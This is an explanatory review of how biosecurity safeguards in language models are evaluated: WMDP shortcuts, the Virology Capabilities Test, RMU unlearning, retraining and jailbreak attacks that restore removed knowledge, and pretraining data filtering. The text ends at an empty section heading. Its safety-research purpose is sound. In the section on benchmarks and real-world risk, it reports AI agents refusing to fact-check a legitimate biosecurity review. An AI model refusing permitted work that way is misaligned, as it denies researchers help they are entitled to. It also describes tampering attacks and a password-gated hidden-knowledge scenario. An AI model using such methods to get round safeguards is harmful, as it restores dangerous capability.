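The formula assumes that a model without the knowledge guesses at random, but such a model can often do better than chance. People who write exam questions tend to make the right option longer and more precise than the wrong ones, because it has to be clearly correct. *Deep Ignorance* reports that choosing the longest option every time scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. Someone who used this trick and knew no biology would appear, by the formula, to know 28% of the answers.

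*Deep Ignorance* then gave three language models the answer options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%. All three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 20. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this fully, since one model's training data reportedly ended before WMDP came out.

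A model can sometimes use real knowledge to answer from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling, which requires knowing something about the four items. *BenchMarker* therefore has models reconstruct the missing question, and reports a shortcut only if they choose the right option but reconstruct the wrong question.

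*Deep Ignorance* simply dropped all 405 questions, leaving 868 that are resistant to shortcuts. The paper's model trained on unfiltered data scored 73% on the dropped questions and 43% on the rest. Its model trained on heavily filtered data had far less chance to learn the biology, but still scored 49% on the dropped questions, compared with 35% on the rest. Its overall score of 40% therefore overstates what it knew.

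Dropping the questions that three models can answer without reading them makes the test fairer, but it also makes it harder, because those questions are likely to be easy in other ways too. This probably accounts for part of that gap as well.

In fill-in scoring, also called cloze scoring, the evaluator gives the model the question without the list of options, then calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice, so blind guessing still gives 25%.

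Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words. Suppose a model gives each word of a five-word answer a probability of 0.5, and each word of a two-word answer a probability of 0.3. The longer answer has a probability of about 0.03 and the shorter one 0.09, even though each word of the longer answer is more probable. Evaluators correct for this by averaging over tokens, the word fragments that models process.

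Some questions, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, make no sense in the fill-in format, so *Deep Ignorance* kept only 1,076 of the biology questions. Its filtered models scored at about chance on these. Their remaining advantage on the 868 shortcut-resistant questions may therefore have come from comparing the options. But fill-in scoring is also harder, and it can miss knowledge that a model would show if it saw the options. Using both formats gives evaluators a better idea of the range in which a model's knowledge lies.

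The same team found further evidence of shortcuts when it trained some filtered models on deliberately false text about biology. It expected their scores to fall, but they often rose. The team suspects that text that sounded like biology, even when it was wrong, made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

Shortcuts can also distort tampering tests. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 WMDP cyber questions after a tampering attack. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, and in 14% of the other seven. Some of the improvement may have come from the model regaining test-taking shortcuts rather than hazardous knowledge, though with so few questions the difference could also be due to chance.

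Scoring rules can also discourage guessing. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) recommends borrowing some from human exams, including negative marking, which deducts points for wrong answers and lets test-takers skip questions. With four options and a penalty of a third of a point, blind guessing earns nothing on average. Negative marking does not solve the shortcut problem, because a model that is right 46% of the time by choosing the longest option would still score well above zero.

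### Questions that the removal text does not answer

Researchers who use WMDP as a target usually assume that the removal text covers the knowledge needed to answer the questions. If it does, a model that has unlearned the text should score close to 25%. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption in *SHRED* after their unlearning method lowered the cyber score by only three to five points.

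They took the longer words from each correct answer, leaving out very common ones, and searched for them in the removal text. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cyber questions. A matching word does not mean that the text teaches the answer, so they also read five of the cyber matches closely and found that four were coincidences. In one, the answer used "address" in a different technical sense from the document. Another question asked for the output of a short program, which a model has to work out step by step and could not have learned from the text.

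Hu and colleagues estimate from this that the removal text teaches the answers to 10% to 15% of the cyber questions. The estimate is very rough, because one genuine match in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 70%, and the five were the first matches on the list, not a random sample. The word search can also miss a document that teaches an answer in different words. Hu and colleagues also had a reason to look for faults in the benchmark, because their method had done poorly on it. The mismatch is probably real, though, since more than half of the cyber questions had no matching word.

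An unlearning method could remove everything in the supplied documents and still leave the model's cyber score well above chance. If the score falls to chance level, 25%, the method must have disrupted abilities that the documents never taught, perhaps including the ability to follow a program. Hu and colleagues conclude that the cyber part of the test measures capability across a whole domain, and they still consider it useful for that purpose.

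The problem looks smaller in biology, where the removal text includes the papers the questions are based on. But nobody on the team read a sample of the biology matches, so the 92.9% may also include many coincidental ones.

### Testing practical laboratory skill

WMDP mostly tests facts that a person could look up. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced in 2025, comes closer to measuring tacit knowledge because it covers problems that come up during experiments. In a typical question, an experiment has gone wrong and the test-taker has to say what to do about it. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped develop the test's 322 questions, many of which include an image.

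Experts find the questions hard, averaging 22.1% in the paper by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety that introduced VCT. Several statements in a question can be true, and an answer counts only if it selects all of them and no others. With five statements there are 31 possible selections, so a blind guess would succeed about 3% of the time. The chance level on WMDP, which has four options per question, is 25%, so scores on the two tests are not directly comparable.

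When VCT came out, several models, including OpenAI's o3, scored higher than most of the virologists who took it. This is stronger evidence of useful knowledge than a high WMDP score, because VCT's questions cover the kinds of problems that stop real experiments. VCT also has a human baseline, without which an evaluator could not tell whether a score of, say, 40% would impress a trained biologist.

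A model can beat the experts and still be wrong much of the time, since the experts answered only about one question in five correctly. A virologist at work can consult colleagues, repeat a step or run another check, but the exam allows none of this. A low expert average can also mean that some of the official answers are debatable. Comparisons between models also need care, because a score on only the questions without images doesn't measure the ability to interpret images.

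The problems in VCT are also well described, because a virologist has already noticed that something is wrong, chosen the relevant details and taken a clear picture. A beginner might not notice the fault, or might describe it too badly for even a very good adviser to help. Even with the right advice from a model, the beginner still has to carry it out.

### From a benchmark score to an estimate of risk

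SecureBio's *2025 in Review* says that all the leading AI companies have cited SecureBio's tests in their safety documents, but it calls the relation between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviewed the literature on this relation in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) to establish what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far that is from an estimate of real risk.

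To estimate the risk of an attack, an analyst would need to know how many people want to carry one out, whether they can get materials and equipment, and how often a model's help would turn failure into success. A question test measures only part of the last of these, and even there, success on single questions can mislead. A person who gets each step of a ten-step project right 90% of the time would complete the project only 35% of the time with one attempt per step, but nearly always with unlimited attempts.

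The Center anticipated the objection that attackers are limited by materials and equipment rather than knowledge. It replied that laboratory automation and outsourcing may reduce those obstacles, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them. Both replies are reasonable arguments for measuring knowledge, but neither establishes how much danger a given score represents.

A high score can also overstate what people get from a model in practice. Turner gave a group of AI agents a draft of the review and asked them to check its facts against the published literature. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, so Turner checked the facts by hand. The models probably had most of the relevant knowledge, but a biosecurity researcher with a legitimate task could not use it.

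Progress in AI has also weakened the tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that public biology benchmarks, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skill, had all rapidly become saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high for the tests to separate them. Epoch AI was unsure what the saturation implied about danger, because the tests leave out many complications of real work.

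Saturation affects individual questions differently, and this is one reason to keep the tests. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

*P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))*

Suppose one model has an ability of 4 and a newer one an ability of 5. They will answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly 98% and 99% of the time, so it hardly distinguishes them. At difficulty 4.5, the rates are 38% and 62%. An average over a thousand easy questions and fifty hard ones would show little of the improvement.

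In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of analysis for the research organisation RAND. They found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but a group of difficult ones still separates the models. Recent gains were concentrated in those difficult tasks, which researchers believe are most relevant to real risks. Evaluators can therefore still detect improvements in newer models if they drop the easy questions and report the hard ones separately.

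Question tests are also much faster than trials with human participants, which can cover only a few models. A researcher can run the same questions before and after applying a safeguard, at every stage of an attempt to undo it, and on a dozen different models. Most of the faults described above make a single score hard to interpret, but they matter less when comparing two versions of one model, provided that the researcher uses shortcut-resistant questions, tries more than one format and checks that the safeguard has not simply changed how the model answers test questions.

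## Experiments that remove knowledge from a trained model and test whether it returns

Researchers use tampering tests to check whether unlearning has removed a model's knowledge or only hidden it. In most experiments on real hazardous topics so far, the knowledge has returned after very little retraining. Much of this work starts from RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the method the Center for AI Safety published with WMDP in 2024.

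### How RMU works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, the model's internal activity, and passes it to the next layer. RMU trains the model so that its activity in one fairly early layer becomes useless on hazardous text but stays the same on ordinary text. The training minimises a loss, a number that is high when the model is far from what the developer wants. The loss has two parts:

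*forget loss = average of ‖new activity − c × u‖² over the tokens of hazardous text*

*retain loss = average of ‖new activity − old activity‖² over the tokens of ordinary text*

*total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss*

The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance. The developer picks the direction *u* at random once and keeps it fixed. *c* sets the size of the target activity, and α sets the weight of the retain loss. The old activity comes from an untouched copy of the model.

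If each token had only two numbers, the activity on a hazardous word might be (3, 1) and the target (60, 80). The squared distance is 57² + 79² = 9,490, so training pushes the activity strongly towards the target. On an ordinary word, the activity might have drifted from (2, 5) to (2.1, 4.9), which adds a squared distance of only 0.02. By the end of training, hazardous text produces very large numbers in the chosen layer, and the later layers cannot process them properly.

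An earlier version of RMU steered the model's activity towards that of a novice in the subject. The Center then found that the direction made no difference and that the effect came from the size of the activity. RMU therefore scrambles the model's processing once the text looks hazardous, rather than teaching the model to respond as a novice would.

The 2024 results were much better than those of earlier methods. The table gives each score before and after RMU.

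| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

All six WMDP scores ended slightly above the range for blind guessing. The Center also tried three older methods on Zephyr-7B. The most effective of them in biology lowered the biology score only to 43.8%, and the MMLU score fell to 51.2%. RMU was also fairly selective. Zephyr-7B's chemistry score, which the Center had not tried to lower, stayed at 45.8%, although losses were larger in subjects close to the targets.

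The Center checked for hidden knowledge in two ways. It trained simple classifiers, called probes, to pick the right answer from the unlearned model's internal activity, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. It also ran an automated search for jailbreaks on one question from each domain. The search succeeded within 50 rounds on the original Yi-34B, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 rounds.

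The Center concluded from the probes that RMU did more than hide the information superficially. But it acknowledged that RMU changes only three layers and so may obscure knowledge more than remove it. In a further experiment, retraining restored a related model's cyber score. The Center argued that RMU was meant for closed models, whose developers can apply it as the last step before release. It left the problem of retraining open-weight models for later work.

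### What counts as a return

Retraining an unlearned model shows little about whether it kept the removed knowledge unless there is a baseline for comparison. If testers retrain the model on 500 facts and it then answers questions about those facts, the same training would also have taught them to a model that never knew them. Fast recovery seems more suggestive of retained knowledge than slow recovery, but Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that nobody can say how fast recovery must be to indicate this without a reliable baseline.

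One possible baseline is a model that never saw the unwanted data, which *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses as its standard of success. Training such a model on harmless text should not make it produce the unwanted content, but the same training often brings that content back in an unlearned model.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made this comparison with image classifiers, which take little compute to train. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the forgotten images to about 50%. The team then trained the classifiers only on images they were supposed to remember, and accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100%. In classifiers trained from scratch without the forgotten images, accuracy on those images stayed at 50%. The retraining data contained none of the forgotten images, so the information must have survived in the weights.

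*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied how unrelated training can restore specific knowledge, using a network small enough for researchers to read what its weights encode. Erasing a concept changed the weights only slightly, just enough to make the concept unidentifiable. When later training on other material restored the concept, it mostly moved the weights back along the path the erasure had taken. Large language models may behave differently, but the result suggests why a shallow change is easy to reverse.

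### Testing with held-out facts

For a large language model, training a comparison model from scratch would mean repeating pretraining. Deeb and Roger avoided this. They took a set of facts that unlearning was supposed to remove, split it at random into two groups, retrained the model on one group and tested it on the other.

The method works only if the facts are independent. Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980, for instance, does not help anyone work out that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975. If retraining the model on some of the facts restores correct answers about the others, those answers must have been in the weights already. Unlearning had made the model fail on the whole group of questions, and retraining on some of them reversed the failure on the rest.

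The test is based on a strict definition of removal. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the original model's training text would have been different, so its weights would have been slightly different too. Unlearning has fully removed the fact only if nobody could tell from the resulting weights which year was correct. In information theory terms, the mutual information between the weights and the answer must be zero.

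Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. One of the others trained the model to make the unwanted text less likely, and the other trained it on wrong answers. The pair tuned each method so that performance on material the model should keep fell by no more than 5%. They used historical dates, MMLU subjects and a filtered version of WMDP. To keep the WMDP facts independent, they dropped questions that tested skills or overlapped with others, which left only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cyber questions. In each run they retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157. They measured the result as a ratio:

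*recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining*

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets. The rate doesn't correct for guessing, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, or about 81% of the original knowledge after correcting for guessing. Deeb and Roger also tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that the Center had released, and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

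Two controls support this reading. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years, so that knowing some could not help a model guess the others. They took a model that had never seen the list and retrained it on one part, and it scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above chance. In the second, they kept the knowledge in the model but hid it, by teaching the birth years to half of the layers and training only the other half to suppress them. Retraining raised accuracy on the suppressed birth years from about a third to more than 80%.

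### The exception for newly taught facts

The one apparent success for unlearning also came from the invented birthdays. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned an ordinary model on them, then applied the unlearning methods. In the first version of the paper, retraining recovered the birthdays. After a reviewer asked about repeated names, Deeb and Roger found that some names were listed with more than one birth year. Once they corrected the list, retraining could no longer recover most of the information for two of the methods.

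Unlearning may therefore work better on facts that a model learned recently in fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) also found that, in models that handle images as well as text, fine-tuned knowledge collapsed much faster under unlearning than pretrained knowledge. Many researchers test their methods on TOFU, a set of invented author biographies that they first have to teach the model. Models acquire weapons knowledge mostly in pretraining, so good results on TOFU may not carry over to it.

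The cause is less clear. One reader of Roger's post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* suggested that random birthdays have nothing in common, so a model stores each one separately and retraining on some cannot restore the others. Roger replied that exact historical dates also have little in common, yet retraining restored them about as well as it restored WMDP and MMLU answers. If separate storage were the explanation, retraining should have restored the dates better than the birthdays but less well than the WMDP and MMLU answers.

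Another reader thought the test might be too strict. Even if developers could remove everything a model knew about Harry Potter, the gap might be distinctive enough that a little retraining would fill it in. Roger replied that removal offers little protection if an attacker can rebuild the missing knowledge from the gap. The objection also applies less to independent facts, since an attacker shouldn't be able to recover an exact date from a gap unless the model still stores the date in some form.

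Deeb and Roger acknowledge two limits of the design. It works for facts but not for skills such as programming, because practicing one part of a skill teaches the rest. A removal method might also hide each fact in a different part of the model, in which case retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. A method could therefore pass the test without removing the knowledge, though failing is still strong evidence that the knowledge remains.

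### Eight methods under the same attacks

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison that addresses whether any other method does better than RMU. The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions from each at different stages. They also included one more public model, for a total of 65. They tried to recover the biology knowledge from each model in 11 ways. Five changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model's weights or internal activity.

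To rank the methods before any attack, the team used this score:

*unlearning score = (fall in WMDP biology score − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP biology score − chance)*

A score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing on WMDP and has lost no general ability. The best method, representation rerouting, lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 70% to 26% and general ability by one point, so its score was (44 − 1) / 45, or 0.96.

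The results under attack were different. In the table, the attack columns show the highest score that any attack of that type achieved. Fluency is a conversation grade out of 10.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WMDP biology | After prompt attacks | After tampering | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 7.6 |
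| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

Models treated with the other four methods scored between 64% and 67% after tampering. Only the model treated with Tamper Attack Resistance kept a low score, but it could barely write fluent text, so its score is weak evidence for the method.

The retraining attacks were also small, using at most 128 examples and 16 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the biology score by more than 25 points.

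Che and colleagues did not separate the facts as Deeb and Roger had, so the models may have learned some of the answers during the attack. This can explain only a small part of the recovery, because RMU's 31-point rise equals more than 370 extra correct answers and the attack used only 128 examples.

Prompt attacks raised the score of the model treated with representation rerouting by only two points, so on their own they would have made the method look very robust. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two retraining attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried prompt attacks that most of the team had not seen, and retraining still matched or beat them on 60 models. A developer can therefore use retraining attacks to get a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might extract, even from a closed model, whose users can change only the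 prompt. However, all 65 models came from the same original, and others may behave differently.

Indirect questions can also recover more unlearned knowledge than direct ones. For example, a tester might ask which river runs through the town where someone was born, instead of asking for the birthplace. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that for five methods, including RMU, such questions recovered more of the unlearned facts on most of the models it tested. Benchmarks that mostly ask direct questions, such as WMDP, may therefore understate how much knowledge remains.

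### Looking for leftover knowledge inside the model

Retraining is slow and its result depends on the tester's skill, so some researchers look for leftover information directly. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare a model's internal activity before and after unlearning. They ask how well each version's activity reveals whether a passage belonged to the data that the model was supposed to forget. They then split the information into parts:

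*information in the original model = erased part + residual part*

*information in the unlearned model = new part + residual part*

The residual part is the information that the original and unlearned models share. Suppose the original model's activity carries 0.9 bits of information about whether a passage belonged to the forgotten data, where 1 bit would be enough to tell every time. If the unlearned model carries 0.7 bits and shares 0.6 of them with the original, then the residual part is 0.6 bits and unlearning erased the other 0.3.

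To estimate the shared part, Goel and colleagues train one simple classifier on each version and require the two to agree. This gives a lower bound, so a high figure is firm evidence that information remains, but the classifiers may have missed information when the figure is low. On TOFU and on a collection of news articles and Harry Potter material, they found that information about the forgotten data survived under all the main methods, even where the methods scored well on the usual measures. Models that retained more of this information were also more vulnerable to attacks that try to reconstruct the data.

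This audit would need changes before being applied to weapons knowledge, because it measures whether a model can recognise the forgotten data, not whether it knows what the data says. In TOFU, the biographies to forget look just like the ones to keep, so recognising them implies some memory of them. But any model that can tell virology from other subjects could recognise a set of virology papers, even if it had lost every dangerous detail. RMU would make recognition even easier, since it makes the model's activations on hazardous text unusually large.

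The Center's probes found almost none of the right answers in RMU models, yet retraining later brought most of them back. Deeb and Roger explain that a probe can read only the activity that a question produces, while the weights may store information that does not appear in that activity.

### What an unlearned model says when asked

Low accuracy also doesn't show how a model responds to users. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared nine unlearning methods by whether the resulting models admit that they cannot answer. None met the paper's standard. RMU did best overall, but its models tended to invent answers. Asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart, an RMU model made up a description. A model from another family of methods repeated meaningless tokens.

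A doctor or student with a legitimate question could act on a confident false answer, though invented answers might seem harmless or even useful when an attacker is asking.

Training a model to say "I don't know" has a different fault. In the team's tests, this method produced many refusals while accuracy on the WMDP biology questions stayed high. Gu and colleagues therefore count a refusal only if it survives a follow-up question:

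*stable refusal rate = share refused at first × share of those refused again*

If a model refuses 80 out of 100 questions and then keeps refusing only 40 of those 80, its stable refusal rate is 40%.

They also found false signs of ignorance in multiple-choice tests. Some heavily damaged models often picked an added "I don't know" option, and still picked it often after the team replaced its wording with a sentence about liking the weather in California. When the team placed the option at random, the rate fell towards chance, because the models had been choosing a position on the list regardless of the wording.

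The team's own method, ReVa, trains an RMU model further so that it acknowledges its limits. It nearly doubled the stable refusal rate of the next-best method. This makes the model more useful to ordinary users, but it is little evidence of what the model still contains. Retraining restores most of what RMU suppresses, so a model that answers "I don't know" may be unable to retrieve knowledge that someone could still recover from its weights.

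### The price of resistance

Several newer methods aim to make forgetting survive retraining. One approach requires the forgetting to hold at all nearby settings of the weights as well as the current one, so that a small change to the weights will not undo it. This usually damages the model's other abilities.

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, tuned four methods on Zephyr-7B until the model scored about 26% on WMDP with each, then compared its remaining general knowledge. The original model scored 58.1% on MMLU. The method designed to resist retraining left it at 41.4%, while the other three left it between 53.5% and 54.2%. After correction for guessing, the resistant method halved the share of MMLU answers that the model knew, from 44% to 22%. The methods differ in several ways, so resistance alone may not explain the whole gap.

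SAUL, the team's own method, kept the most general knowledge of the four. It trains the model to forget only until the model's loss on the unwanted text reaches a chosen threshold, then focuses on preserving everything else. Choi and colleagues do not claim that it resists attempts to recover the knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a similar advance. Its method beat RMU on WMDP with slightly higher MMLU scores, though these remained below the original models' scores. Both results concern how well a method suppresses answers without losing other knowledge, and neither shows that the suppressed answers would not return.

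*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests for recovery by retraining models on 60 samples. Afterward, a standard unlearned version of Zephyr-7B scored 63% on WMDP biology, almost the same as the original model, while a hardened version scored 36%. The difference is large, but 60 samples is less than half of what Che and colleagues allowed and a tenth of what Deeb and Roger used. The paper's conclusion that its method effectively prevents recovery holds only for attacks using about 60 samples.

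### What a test budget means

A tampering test always has a budget, such as a number of examples, steps or hours of computing. If a model withstands 16 steps of retraining, an attacker using that kind of retraining needs at least 17. This result is a lower bound on the attacker's effort, but it does not show that the knowledge is absent, because the knowledge might return at step 50.

Even the lower bound applies only to the attacks that testers tried, since a different way of retraining might succeed within the same 16 steps. Deeb and Roger examined a method designed to make fine-tuning difficult and recovered the information after searching more widely for a retraining set-up that worked. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports the same result for a range of published methods, none of which prevented relearning when the search was broad enough. Testers'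 search effort is therefore part of the budget, although papers report it less prominently than the number of steps.

For the same reason, two papers' claims of resistance are hard to compare unless both used the same attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks and defences in one toolkit and scores them the same way. It measures general ability after tampering as well as harmful behaviour, which matters because an attacker gains little from a model that the attack has ruined.

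Roger describes a case in which the held-out-facts test would miss hazardous knowledge no matter how much retraining it used. If a developer could make a model truly resistant to retraining, the developer could also train it to reveal that knowledge only to someone who supplied a password. The knowledge would still be in the weights. The test works at present partly because all known forms of resistance can be broken. If resistance improved, a good result would be harder to interpret, because the knowledge might be hidden rather than removed.

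Relearning tests are more informative when testers also measure how much training a model that never had the knowledge would need. If an unlearned model regains a skill in 100 steps and a model that never had it takes 10,000, most of the skill was still there. If both take about 10,000, unlearning worked nearly as well as never teaching the skill, and an attacker gains little by starting from the unlearned model.

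In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical text as a harmless stand-in and measured how much of it a model needed in fine-tuning to match one whose pretraining had included it. Filtering the text out of pretraining made the knowledge harder to acquire than unlearning it afterwards did, in line with *Deep Ignorance*. In a model with a billion parameters, filtering combined with active suppression of the knowledge during pretraining raised the amount of text needed to more than 20 times that for filtering alone. Stronger suppression also reduced performance on the data the model was supposed to keep, though this trade-off improved as models got larger.

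## Experiments that keep hazardous text out of the training data

A model that never read about a topic has no hidden knowledge for retraining to bring back, unlike a model whose knowledge was only hidden by unlearning. Researchers test this idea by training two models from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on the same text without the hazardous documents. The most detailed public experiment of this kind on a language model is *Deep Ignorance*, whose filtered models withstood much more retraining than earlier defences had. In October 2026, another team spent about $80 on computing to restore what filtering had removed from a protein model. A lead author of *Deep Ignorance* now thinks its account of filtering was too optimistic.

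### A filter in two stages

EleutherAI and its partners had more than 400 million web documents to check, and having a large language model read them all would have cost too much. Their filter therefore starts with a search for about 6,000 technical terms, which a language model took from papers that experts had labelled as close to hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data without further checks. The rest go to a small classifier that the team trained to tell papers like the labelled ones from ordinary text, and it removes the documents that look too risky.

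In a trial on labelled documents, the word search flagged 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. For example, it might flag a hospital's page on vaccine side effects because the page uses two of the terms. The classifier can return such pages to the training data.

The team used two main versions of the filter. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document the word search flags. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The weak filter is identical in the main stage but uses the classifier in the final one, where it removed 4.96%. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, training repeated some of the remaining text to reach that total.

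Running both stages of the filter on all the data added 0.83% to the computing needed to train one model. A larger language model used more than two-thirds of the added computing to label and write examples for the classifier. The computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model trained on it, so filtering the same documents for a model ten times larger would add less than 0.1%.

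### What the filtered models knew

The table shows scores on the biology part of WMDP, using the 868 shortcut-resistant questions and fill-in scoring. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of everyday reasoning and reading.

| Model | Shortcut-resistant questions | Fill-in scoring | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
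| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

After correction for guessing, the unfiltered model answered about 24% of the shortcut-resistant questions correctly and the weakly filtered model about 12%. With fill-in scoring, the figures are 15% and 2%. Filtering therefore removed about half of the tested knowledge by the first measure and nearly all of it by the second. The two filtered models' scores differ by only 12 questions on the shortcut-resistant set, which could easily be chance.

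The weak filter did no visible damage to general performance. The average score on general tests rose, but almost all of the gain came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and the MMLU score hardly changed. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions cannot explain why the weakly filtered model scored lower on WMDP than the unfiltered one. The filter might have removed exam-style text along with hazardous text, leaving filtered models less used to the format, so O'Brien and colleagues trained both models on nearly 99,000 harmless exam questions. Both gained about two points on the hazardous questions, and the gap between them stayed the same.

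These models were weak, however. The team trained them only until the unfiltered version reached about 50% on the full set of biology questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a public model of similar size, scored 64.6% on the shortcut-resistant questions, which means it could answer about 53% of them without guessing, more than twice as many as the unfiltered model. A more capable model might infer more of the missing material from the remaining text.

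### Retraining the filtered models

The team then retrained its models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps. The longest earlier test in its survey of similar work had run for 3,000 steps. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's.

For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This kind of method, which Che and colleagues tested as representation rerouting, disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted topic. A small amount of retraining on relevant text returned this model to about its original score. Even retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, since such retraining tends to bring back what a model still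 stores.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not many. Someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands, and the extra steps cost little. In their summary of *Deep Ignorance*, they claimed only "tamper-resistance", not "tamper-robustness", because they did not expect filtering to survive unlimited training on good data. They hoped attackers would struggle to obtain such data. Based on the cost of building WMDP, they estimated that a good retraining set might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expertise.

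Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. The team examined two models with 1.7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained, one with toxic and harmful text and one without. On a scale from 0 to 1 for successful help with harmful requests, retraining brought the unfiltered model to 0.55 and the filtered one to 0.56. When the prompt included examples of harmful answers, the filtered model gave more harmful help, scoring 0.85 against the unfiltered model's 0.67.

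O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model learns precise scientific facts from a small share of its training documents, which a filter can find. They also suspect that a model needs no precise knowledge to agree to a harmful request. If they are right, a developer who filters out weapons text still has to train the model to refuse harmful requests.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information about the filtered topic when it is given in the prompt. To measure how well, the team had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on the topic, each meant to be hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the abstract at hand. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one.

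The test always gave the models the right passage. A real search also returns irrelevant or mistaken pages, so the results probably overstate how well a filtered model would do with a browser. The test did not measure how much filtering would hinder planning a project from many sources, which is much harder than finding an answer in a short abstract.

Filtered models with circuit breaking added often failed to answer even when the supplied passage contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts reasoning about the topic wherever the information comes from. The combination also did better than either defence alone against several other attacks. But when the team both retrained the models and supplied the text, every defence failed. Retraining disabled the circuit breaking, and the passage then provided the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

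Critics of filtering argue that even if a filter worked perfectly and a model knew nothing about some weapon, an agent built on that model could still look the information up with a web browser and reason about it. To prevent this, a developer needs a model that declines to help or a monitor that watches what it does. If these safeguards work reliably, the filter seems unnecessary.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for closed models, though a developer may still want the filter in case the monitor fails. It is much weaker for open-weight models, because users can remove both the monitor and the refusals. If the training data was filtered, those users at least have to find the missing information.

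The ability to use supplied text can even be an advantage for closed models. EleutherAI suggests that a developer could train one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of dual-use research only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get detailed help that the model could not give an anonymous customer.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's results

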